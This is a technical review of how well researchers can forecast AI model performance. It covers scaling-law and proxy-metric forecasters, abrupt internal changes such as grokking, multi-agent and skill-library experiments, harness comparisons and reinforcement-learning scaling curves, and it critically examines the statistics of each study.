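In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to extend the curves instead of using a formula. For each forecast, NeuNeu takes a model's scores on a task at earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training), the amount of compute between those checkpoints, and how far ahead to forecast. It also takes the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigned to each of 256,000 tokens of held-out text. NeuNeu compresses these probabilities into a summary that keeps more of the pattern than the single average loss used in an ordinary scaling law, so two models with the same average but different strengths can get different forecasts. It predicts five percentiles of the likely score, from the 10th to the 90th.

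The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 training runs covering 24 text datasets and six model sizes up to 1 billion parameters. They then used it to predict scores for the last 80% of new runs from the first 20%, so the predictions extended at most a factor of five in compute. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted to each task.

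The researchers gave the logistic curve the true future loss, which was an unfair advantage, but only the neural forecasters received the new run's early scores. Those scores seem to matter most, since a version of NeuNeu that received no information about loss achieved about 90% of the improvement. The errors are small partly because scores on these tasks do not vary much. On the ten benchmarks for which Hu and colleagues list results, always guessing the average score from the training runs would have given an error of about 5.5 points, compared with 1.8 for NeuNeu.

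Hu and colleagues also tested calibration, which few other forecasters of scaling have done. NeuNeu's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores. They also had it predict, from the beginnings of two runs, which would finish with the higher score. It was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve and 50% for random guessing.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have the model under study read worked solutions to a task's problems instead of solving the problems itself. The solutions are written by a human expert or a strong AI model. At every token, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and the researchers compare these with what the expert wrote, for example by recording whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely. They combine ten such measures with eight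 ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 possible "proxy metrics". To choose one for a task, they fit each proxy's curve to the first half of the early checkpoints and keep the proxy that best predicts the second half.

The reasoning is that a model may assign high probability to an expert's next step well before it can solve a problem alone. Researchers can then see it improving while its score is still no better than chance.

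The longest forecast used a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Patel and colleagues fitted the relationship between proxy and score up to step 80,000 and used it to predict scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error on ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. In a separate test on harder reasoning problems, they extrapolated the proxies rather than scores over about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range.

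The averages hide large differences between tasks. This table gives the errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | NeuNeu (Hu and colleagues) | Logistic curve (Hu and colleagues) | Proxy (Patel and colleagues) | Loss (Patel and colleagues) | Compute (Patel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| BoolQ | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
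| CommonsenseQA | 2.6 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| SocialIQA | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

The two papers forecast different runs over different distances, so comparing their columns doesn't show which method is better. Within each paper, the error depends heavily on the task. Both new methods were within half a point on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, but every method was off by more than three points on BoolQ. The proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, the curve based on compute was almost exactly right, while the proxy was off by nearly seven points. Each of these figures from Patel and colleagues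 comes from one model at one final checkpoint, so some of the close forecasts may be luck.

Both methods also need the large training run to have started. A laboratory would already have used a fifth of its compute under NeuNeu's test design, and about 6% with the OLMo forecast. The forecasts therefore come early enough to stop a disappointing run, but too late to help decide whether to start it. Patel and colleagues rank training datasets before the large run begins. They trained models with 4 to 90 million parameters on the 25 datasets in the DataDecide collection and used a proxy to predict which datasets would produce better models with 1 billion parameters. They ranked more than 85% of the pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Neither team has tested its method on agents that carry out long tasks, or on open-ended writing.

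### Sudden changes inside a model

A model can also change abruptly on the inside while its loss, as an average over many tokens, barely moves.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that transformers with at least two layers form induction heads within a short period early in training. An induction head is a component that makes the model more likely to repeat earlier sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once in a text, it makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". As these heads formed, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, but the loss curve showed only a small bump.

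Researchers at OpenAI reported a more extreme case, called grokking, in the same year. They trained small networks on some of the possible sums in arithmetic with remainders and kept others for testing. The networks soon memorised the training sums but did badly on the rest. In some runs, they learned the general rule after about a thousand times as many steps as memorising had taken, and then got nearly all the test sums right. The training loss had been close to zero long before then and did not indicate that the improvement was coming.

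In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had grokked addition with remainders. They found that it used trigonometry to do the sums, and that this mechanism had been forming gradually while the test score was still poor. They defined measures of the mechanism's growth that rose steadily before the test score jumped. But they had to understand the finished mechanism first, and forecasters would have no such mechanism to study for an ability that no model has yet acquired.

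Researchers in developmental interpretability, many of them connected with the non-profit Timaeus, try to get round this problem by studying how structure forms in a network during training. One of their main tools is the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how many independent ways of altering the parameters would make the loss worse. It can change when a network reorganises itself, and researchers can estimate it without knowing what the network is learning. In 2024 a team used it to divide the training of a small two-layer language model into stages. These matched changes in what the model had learned, from common pairs of tokens to longer phrases and then induction heads. The team identified the stages after training had finished.

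*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also analyzes training after the fact, and reports that several measures, including word length and vocabulary use, changed abruptly at the same time in a small model. Because these measures are continuous, the result is some evidence that sudden changes are not only an effect of scoring. It does not show that anyone could have predicted when the change would happen.

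The closest thing to a real forecast is a 2023 proposal by Notsawo and colleagues that certain oscillations in the loss during the first few passes through the data indicate whether a small network will grok if training continues. This could save researchers a lot of time, but it predicts whether a known effect will occur in a kind of problem where others have already seen it. Similarly, anyone who trains a new transformer can now expect induction heads to form early, because they have formed early in others. There appears to be no published case of researchers predicting both a previously unknown change inside a large language model and when it would happen.

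### Changing the recipe

A curve from one set of experiments may not hold after even a small change in how researchers train or test the models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two bodies of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve for HellaSwag scores. But when they plotted the same scores against loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better for a given loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, so models trained on it predict code better without being better at HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, switching between the same two measures of loss reversed which training text appeared better.

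They also compared ten tasks that appeared in both the Gadre project and DataDecide. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in DataDecide but changed direction in the Gadre project, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in details such as architecture and prompts. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but the curves had different shapes and very different amounts of noise.

Larger changes make forecasts less accurate. When Hu and colleagues applied their logistic curves to other families of models, including one that was only partly a transformer, the errors were about four times as large as for repeats of familiar runs. NeuNeu did better, but it had the first fifth of each new run to learn from. Laboratories often change their training recipes, sometimes for reasons unrelated to forecasting. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, developers train some small models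 on far more text than the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter because they are cheap to run. A scaling law fitted near that ratio may not describe these models.

A laboratory choosing between a larger model and a better system around its present one therefore needs to know how each project would change the score on the same task, rather than how accurately loss can be forecast. Forecasts of the larger model's score on a familiar benchmark can be off by five points or more, even when made partway through training. If smaller models still score at chance on the task, nobody has shown how to make a reliable forecast before training begins.

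## Experiments that change the system around a fixed model

A laboratory can measure a gain from structure by running the same tasks with the same model before and after changing the system around it. Several researchers have done this with modular systems. Their results show how large the gains can be and often why they occur, and give some idea of how predictable they were.

### Five ways to organise agents

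Researchers at Google and MIT ran an unusually broad experiment of this kind. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs built from language model agents:

- A single agent does all the work in one loop.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task among three agents and reviews what they produce.
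- In a decentralised team, three agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message each other.

The study tested each design with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks. It used only eight of those models on two more benchmarks because Anthropic had withdrawn one. In total, it tested 260 configurations. The tools and task prompts were the same for every design.

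Kim and colleagues say they also matched the budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a centralised team could take up to 45 (three agents, three steps each, up to five rounds). Single agents averaged about 7 turns, and teams averaged between 11 and 44. Hybrid teams used about five times as many tokens per success as single agents. Part of any gain from a team may therefore come from doing more work.

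The table gives the average result for a single agent on each benchmark, and the relative change with the best and worst team designs.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
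| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Centralised teams raised the finance score to 63.1%, while independent teams lowered the planning score to 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, which would not have predicted either result.

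### What the execution traces explain

In the records of one PlanCraft task, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. This split was unnecessary because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on discussion.

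Finance-Agent tasks had more work that could be split among agents. A single agent searched for news about a merger, looked at company filings in limited depth, and then worked through other sources one by one. In a team, one agent covered regulation and news, another read the filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

An engineer who read the tasks beforehand might well have guessed that financial research would suit a team and crafting would not, but the size of either effect would have been much harder to guess. For software engineering, even the direction was hard to guess. Kim and colleagues describe the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as decomposable, yet every team design did slightly worse than a single agent.

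They also scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, based partly on how much each step depended on earlier ones. Finance-Agent scored 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, so the score hardly separates the two tasks on which teams did best and worst. It was also not an independent predictor, because they set it partly by looking at how much the teams had reduced performance.

The traces also show failures that engineers could not find by testing one agent alone, such as misread messages, conflicting assignments and disagreements between agents about the current state of the task. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

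The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the traces, of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. The difference in how often tasks failed was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

### Choosing the best design without knowing its score

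Kim and colleagues then tried to predict performance with an equation that has 20 parameters. Its inputs include the model's general capability, the number of agents and tools, a single agent's score on the task, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages per turn. They divided the 260 configurations into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their measure of accuracy was

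R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The equation scored 0.373, so its typical error was only about a fifth smaller than the error from guessing the average (√(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79).

A version with just four parameters, based on the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents, achieved most of this modest success, scoring 0.360. Each benchmark has a different number of tools, so that number also helps to identify the benchmark. The full equation has the highest AIC of the four versions. AIC penalises extra parameters and lower values are better, so the full equation ranks worst on this measure, although the paper presents it as the best.

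The coordination measures may have added so little because the equation used the same values for a given team design on all six benchmarks. It therefore assigned a centralised team the same efficiency on financial analysis, where dividing the work helped, as on crafting, where dividing the work reduced performance.

The same approach looks much better for choosing a design. Kim and colleagues report that it identified the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out configurations. This is compatible with an R² of 0.373, because a forecast can rank designs correctly even when its predicted scores are wrong. Suppose it predicts 50% for a single agent and 60% for a team, and they actually score 25% and 40%. Anyone who followed the forecast would still have correctly chosen the team. Much of the variation that counts towards R² comes from some benchmarks being harder than others, which doesn't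 matter when choosing a design for one benchmark.

The 87% should be compared with a stronger baseline. Kim and colleagues compared it with random choice, at 20%, and a rule based only on the model's capability, at 54%. Without the equation, an engineer would more naturally choose whichever design had worked best on the same benchmark with other models. That was possible here because the held-out configurations came from benchmarks already in the data. The equation added little if this simpler rule would have been right, say, 80% of the time.

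Identifying the best design is also difficult when the test is small. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration ran on only 20 tasks, so one task was worth five percentage points and the 95% intervals extended about 20 points either way. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a single agent beat three of the team designs by one task, so a second run could easily have produced a different winner.

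The results also changed as the study grew. When it covered four benchmarks and 180 configurations, Kim and colleagues reported an R² of 0.513, and 0.89 for predicting scores on a benchmark left out of the fit. After adding two benchmarks, they reported the same 87% figure but described predicting absolute scores in unfamiliar domains as a challenge.

The cost of a team was more regular than its benefit. For n agents, the average number of turns T approximately followed

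T = 2.72·(n + 0.5)^1.724

with an R² of 0.974. Doubling the size of a team therefore roughly tripled the number of turns. But this curve describes averages over designs. Among teams of three, independent agents took about 11 turns and decentralised agents about 26, so even the cost depended on how the developers had arranged the parts.

### Forecasts for three newer models

Kim and colleagues also applied their equation to three models they had not used to fit it, on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. All three had the same general capability score, slightly above the range in the original data, so the equation gave identical forecasts for all three.

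| Design | Forecast | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralised | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralised | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The average forecast error was 7.7 percentage points, which is large when every result lies between 34% and 50%. The hybrid team was forecast to score highest, but it scored six to nine points below the best design for each of the three models.

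Kim and colleagues emphasise that the equation's average error was smaller for teams (6.1 points) than for single agents (13.8 points). But a laboratory deciding whether to build a team needs to know how much better it would be than a single agent, so an error in either forecast matters. The equation implied that centralised and decentralised teams would do worse than single agents, but they did better with all three models. The equation got the direction of the difference right in only three of the 12 comparisons between a team and a single agent.

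Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the benchmark has only 100 tasks. GPT-5.2's three-point gain could easily disappear in another run. The Gemini models' 14-point gains are less likely to be due to chance.

### When extra agents stop helping

The study also suggests a much simpler rule. Extra agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This makes sense, because a team has less room to improve on a good single agent but still has the overhead of coordination.

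In the equation, the effect of the number of agents depends on

0.040 − 0.236·z

where z is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect becomes negative when z exceeds 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of roughly 45%. The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could be zero or negative. The calculation also holds the coordination measures constant, although in practice they change as soon as a developer adds an agent.

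The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues call it their most robust finding and cite p-values of 0.004 and 0.018 from two stricter tests. But those values belong to a different term in the equation, which reflects only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better. The term for the falling value of extra agents has p-values of 0.105 and 0.084 in the same tests. A related effect, that error-prone designs lose most where a single agent is already good, does pass one of the tests, with a p-value of 0.03.

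The raw results offer better evidence. The rule gave the right direction for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. A single agent scored below 45% in nine of the 16, and at least one of the four team designs beat it in all nine. This is not very surprising, since a team would come first about four times in five if all the designs were equally good. But the single agent beat every team in six of the other seven combinations, which would be very unlikely by chance.

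The rule also worked quite well for the three newer models. The two Gemini models, which scored 36% and 34% alone, each gained 14 points with their best team, while GPT-5.2, which scored 45%, gained three. Part of this pattern may be luck, because an unusually bad single-agent run makes a team's gain look larger. The benchmark averages also include exceptions to the rule. Decentralised teams beat a single agent's 62.9% on Workbench, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent's 34.4% on Terminal-Bench.

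Even so, a developer can apply the rule after running one agent on the task, which takes little work compared with building four kinds of team. The rule is useful for deciding whether to try a team, but not for estimating how much the team would gain.

The effect of upgrading only part of a team is also hard to predict. Seven centralised teams that mixed stronger and weaker models scored on average 12.6 points below teams made entirely of the stronger model, while six mixed decentralised teams scored on average two points above the all-strong teams. A centralised team with a weaker Claude model as orchestrator and a stronger one doing the work scored 42%, but the paper puts this ten points above the all-strong team's score in one place and one point below it in another.

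### One agent with a growing library of skills

Developers can also put the separate parts inside a single agent. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) converts each member of a team into a "skill", a short description with instructions for one kind of work. A single model then chooses among the skills.

Replacing a team of agents with one agent that had the same skills worked well in three small systems built on GPT-4o mini. On mathematics problems, a team that divided the work into planning, solving and checking scored 94%, and the single agent scored 92%. On questions that require combining several facts, the team scored 84% and the single agent 88%. Both scored 100% on programming, but Li checked only whether the code had valid syntax. On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens than the team and took half as long.

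These agents had only three or four skills. To test what happens with more, Li built libraries of up to 200 synthetic skills and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose the right skill for a request. Accuracy was above 90% with 20 skills but only about 20% with 200.

The abstract describes a sharp drop after a critical size and compares it to a phase transition. The results section says accuracy "degrades steadily" beyond 30 skills, and the fitted curve supports this second description. For a library of n skills, accuracy A is

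A = α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

where α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets the steepness of the fall. The two models had κ values of 83.5 and 91.8 and γ values of 1.56 and 1.72. The table shows the curve for values between these, compared with one that really does have a sharp threshold. Both use α = 0.97 and κ = 90.

| Number of skills | Accuracy with γ = 1.65 | Accuracy with γ = 10 |
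|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 97% |
| 50 | 70% | 97% |
| 100 | 44% | 25% |
| 200 | 20% | Below 1% |

The fall is large but gradual, so a developer who added skills a few at a time and kept measuring would anticipate it. Testing only up to 20 skills would not reveal it, because accuracy rose slightly between 5 and 20. Li fitted the curve to all the results, so its close fit (R² above 0.97) doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the fall from small libraries.

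Library size is also only part of the explanation. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. Replacing them with ten pairs of similar skills, such as calculating a sum and calculating an average, lowered accuracy by 18 to 30 points. A forecast based on the number of skills would therefore fail if someone added many near-duplicates. But Li did not test more than 20 clearly different skills, so the effect of size alone remains uncertain.

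The curves fitted to the first library transferred poorly to a second experiment, which used a library of 120 skills in groups of three similar ones. At that size the curves give an accuracy below 40%, but GPT-4o mini scored about 45% and GPT-4o about 63%.

Li then had the models choose a group first and a skill within it second. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy to about 84% and GPT-4o's to about 72%. The weaker model gained roughly four times as much and overtook the stronger one. Each choice involves fewer options, which explains the improvement, but a developer who had tested the method on one model would have badly misjudged its value for the other.

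Li also expected, by analogy with human memory, that longer instructions would make skills harder to choose, but found no clear effect even when the instructions were about ten times as long.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are old models, and choosing the right skill is only part of completing a task, but the problem is still relevant to current systems. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding harnesses and found that nine support a common format for skills. Claude Code, which has 43 tools, delays loading some of them so that the model does not have to consider them all at once.

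### The same model in two harnesses

The experiments on teams varied the coordination of agents. ARC Prize's comparison of two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra mainly concerned memory and context.

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two headline scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history.

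Similar changes had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected Astra to gain as well. But Sol's result is little help in predicting how much. Adding the same 25 points to Astra's standard score gives 88%, while multiplying it by the same factor gives an impossible 181%. The comparison is also imperfect because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games.

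Astra's 37-point gain doesn't show that more elaborate harnesses generally produce much better results. Barbaste and colleagues describe Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of about 100 lines with a single tool. Its developers report results on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because it relies on developers' own figures from different dates and models. But it suggests that on some tasks most of the extra code does little for the score and serves other purposes, such as safety, error recovery and cost control. On ARC-AGI-3, a small change to what the model could remember greatly changed the result, so engineers can't judge a change's importance by how much code it takes.

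One response is to search for improvements automatically instead of trying to forecast them. Barbaste and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which a program repeatedly revised a simple harness using feedback from its runs. The resulting harness scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and also worked with other families of models. Lin and colleagues reached the improvement by trying many versions, but they could explain it by testing components separately. They found that it came from tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the other parts), while changes to the main prompt did not help by themselves.

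Harnesses also change quickly. When Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses across versions released about three months apart, they had to substantially revise three of their general conclusions. Rival developers had copied one another's formats and moved some rules for the model's behaviour from prompts into settings. A forecast based on one version of a harness may become outdated soon after that version is replaced.

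### Whether stronger models gain more from structure

Gu suggests that once models are capable enough, their performance on long tasks depends increasingly on the system around them. This is a hypothesis, and Gu does not claim to have measured the relationship. It matters for forecasting whether a harness that helps a laboratory's current model will help the next one more or less.

The experiments had mixed results on whether stronger or weaker models gain more from changes to the system around them. In the study of teams, agents that performed better alone generally gained less from working with additional agents, and in Li's experiment the weaker model benefited more from grouping the skills. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Astra gained more points from better handling of its history than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol did.

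One possible explanation is that these structures serve different purposes. Some supply something the model lacks, such as a reliable way of choosing among many similar options, and should become less valuable as models improve. Others let a model use an ability it already has, as when a harness preserves what the model has learned about a game. These can become more valuable as the model improves, and they can release the kind of hidden capability that Christiano called an overhang. But the two kinds are easier to tell apart after an experiment than before. Gu notes that a model's reasoning and the quality of its context are hard to separate, because strength in either can make up for weakness in the other.

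The designs in these experiments were all easy to read, which helped researchers explain the results much more than predict them. An engineer could have foreseen that agents would get in each other's way while crafting a wall, or that a model would play better if it could remember its own reasoning. But no one appears to have published an accurate estimate in advance of how large either effect would be, and the most ambitious attempt at a general formula usually got even the direction of the effect wrong for new models.

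For now, the most useful forecasts come from small trials. Running a single agent shows how much room there is to improve, and its traces may show work that could be divided or information the harness discards. A laboratory still has to build and test the new system to estimate the gain. Twenty tasks would probably be enough to notice a collapse as large as the one on PlanCraft, but far too few to detect the small losses that most teams had on SWE-bench Verified.

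## Training experiments with interaction, supervised steps and modules

Developers can test a new harness in a small trial, but testing a new training method takes much more computing. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of reinforcement learning, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). When a run is that large, a laboratory wants to be able to predict its final performance early on.

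### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours at Meta studying whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured the pass rate on them every 100 steps. They describe the pass rate R after an amount of compute C with an S-shaped curve:

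R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. To make a forecast, the researchers ignore roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises fast and less regularly. They then fit A, B and C_mid to the next part of the run and extend the curve.

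In their longest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The forecast ceiling was 0.645, and refitting the curve to the whole run gave 0.655. That difference is small, since ceilings from three repeats of a shorter run varied by up to 0.015 either way.

The fitted curve for this run has a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70. For illustration, we assume the model started with a pass rate of 0.30.

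| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 0.37 |
| 10,909 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 0.58 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 0.64 |

The curve had nearly flattened by the time the forecast began. Doubling the compute from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds less than two percentage points, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have been very close. The conclusion is much the same for starting pass rates of 0.20 or 0.40. The test is good evidence that nothing unexpected happened in the second half of the run, but it does little to show that anyone can forecast a large gain.

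The forecast also depended on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same part of the run predicts a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, or 0.74 if the first 5,000 GPU-hours are left out. The S-shaped curve predicts 0.645 with or without those hours. This stability is a good reason to prefer the curve, but Khatri and colleagues justify their choice partly by how this run turned out, so they didn't make the forecast entirely in advance.

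They mainly use the curves to choose between training recipes, where a curve can be much more useful than the latest score. With 768 answers in each training batch, the fitted ceiling was 0.610 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With 2,048 answers, the ceiling was 0.645, but the model took about four times as many GPU-hours to get halfway. If both started at 0.30, the fitted curves put the smaller batch 13 points ahead at 10,000 GPU-hours and slightly behind by 50,000, so a laboratory that compared the two at 10,000 would have chosen the wrong batch size for a longer run.

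Some of the gains have clear explanations. The software that generated answers and the software that trained the model gave slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorted the training signal. Correcting this with more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But when the researchers removed the fix from ScaleRL, their final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well. The nine-point gain in one recipe was therefore a poor guide to the fix's value in another, even though the researchers understood why it worked.

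A forecast also depends on training staying stable. A recipe based on DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. With the smaller batch, training usually broke down once 10–15% of answers were cut off at the limit. Developers can monitor that percentage as a warning sign, but they would not find it by extending the pass-rate curve.

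### Performance on other tasks

The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve predicts how well a model will learn a familiar kind of problem. A laboratory usually also wants to know how the model will do on other kinds. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose. When they used small batches, however, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the test problems kept rising.

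Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

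They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Over the first 200 steps the two were often almost indistinguishable, so the quality of the early fit did not show which would predict later scores better. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted.

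Whether mathematics training improved or worsened performance on other tasks depended on the model. Cheng and colleagues gave the same training to the Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google. The table gives both models' scores before and after.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
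| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Both models improved at mathematics, but their performance moved in opposite directions on programming, planning and tool use. A developer who used one model's results to predict the other's would have gotten the direction wrong in all three areas.

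To explain such results, Cheng and colleagues compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training. After training, it used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. They argue that reinforcement learning makes the model use strategies that work on the training problems more often on all tasks. This helps on tasks that need those strategies and hurts on tasks that need strategies the model now uses less. The explanation fits the results, but developers cannot yet use it to predict which tasks the model will do worse on.

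If training mostly makes existing strategies more common, developers might predict gains by giving the untrained model many attempts at each problem. This works for some tasks but not others. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, training raised the Qwen model's success rate with one attempt from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems and the trained model 83%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The untrained model could already solve nearly everything the trained model could. But on a puzzle task called BoxNet, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so testing the untrained model this way would have missed many of the problems that the model later solved.

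*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's loss after pretraining strongly predicts its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, more closely than it predicts the score just before reinforcement learning begins. Part of the gain from interaction may therefore be predictable because the gain from scale is. Most of the study's runs covered only the early part of the S-shaped curve, before it levels off, so the paper fits a local slope instead of estimating a ceiling.

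Researchers have made longer forecasts in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over up to a hundredfold increase in compute in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. The choice of metric mattered, as it did in the experiments on scale: Elo scores, relative ratings of the kind used in chess, were much easier to predict than the average reward. In Craftax, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, even though the overall trend was smooth. Both experiments used specialised game-playing networks, and nobody appears to have made an equally long forecast for reinforcement learning on a language model.

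Agents can also improve within a task by learning from what happens as they work. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five leading agents through 134 tasks and about 38,000 hours of interaction, and found that an S-shaped curve again fitted their progress closely. The curve was fitted after the results were known, though the close fit makes a real forecast more plausible.

### Choosing what agents practise on

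Much of the design work in interactive training is choosing environments and tasks, and this choice can matter as much as the amount of training. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same model twice with equal amounts of text and compute but divided the training data differently, which changed the success rate by 14 percentage points.

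They separated the data into the number of environments (sets of tools and rules), the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task. Increasing one at a time, they fitted

L = K·D^(−α) + L_inf

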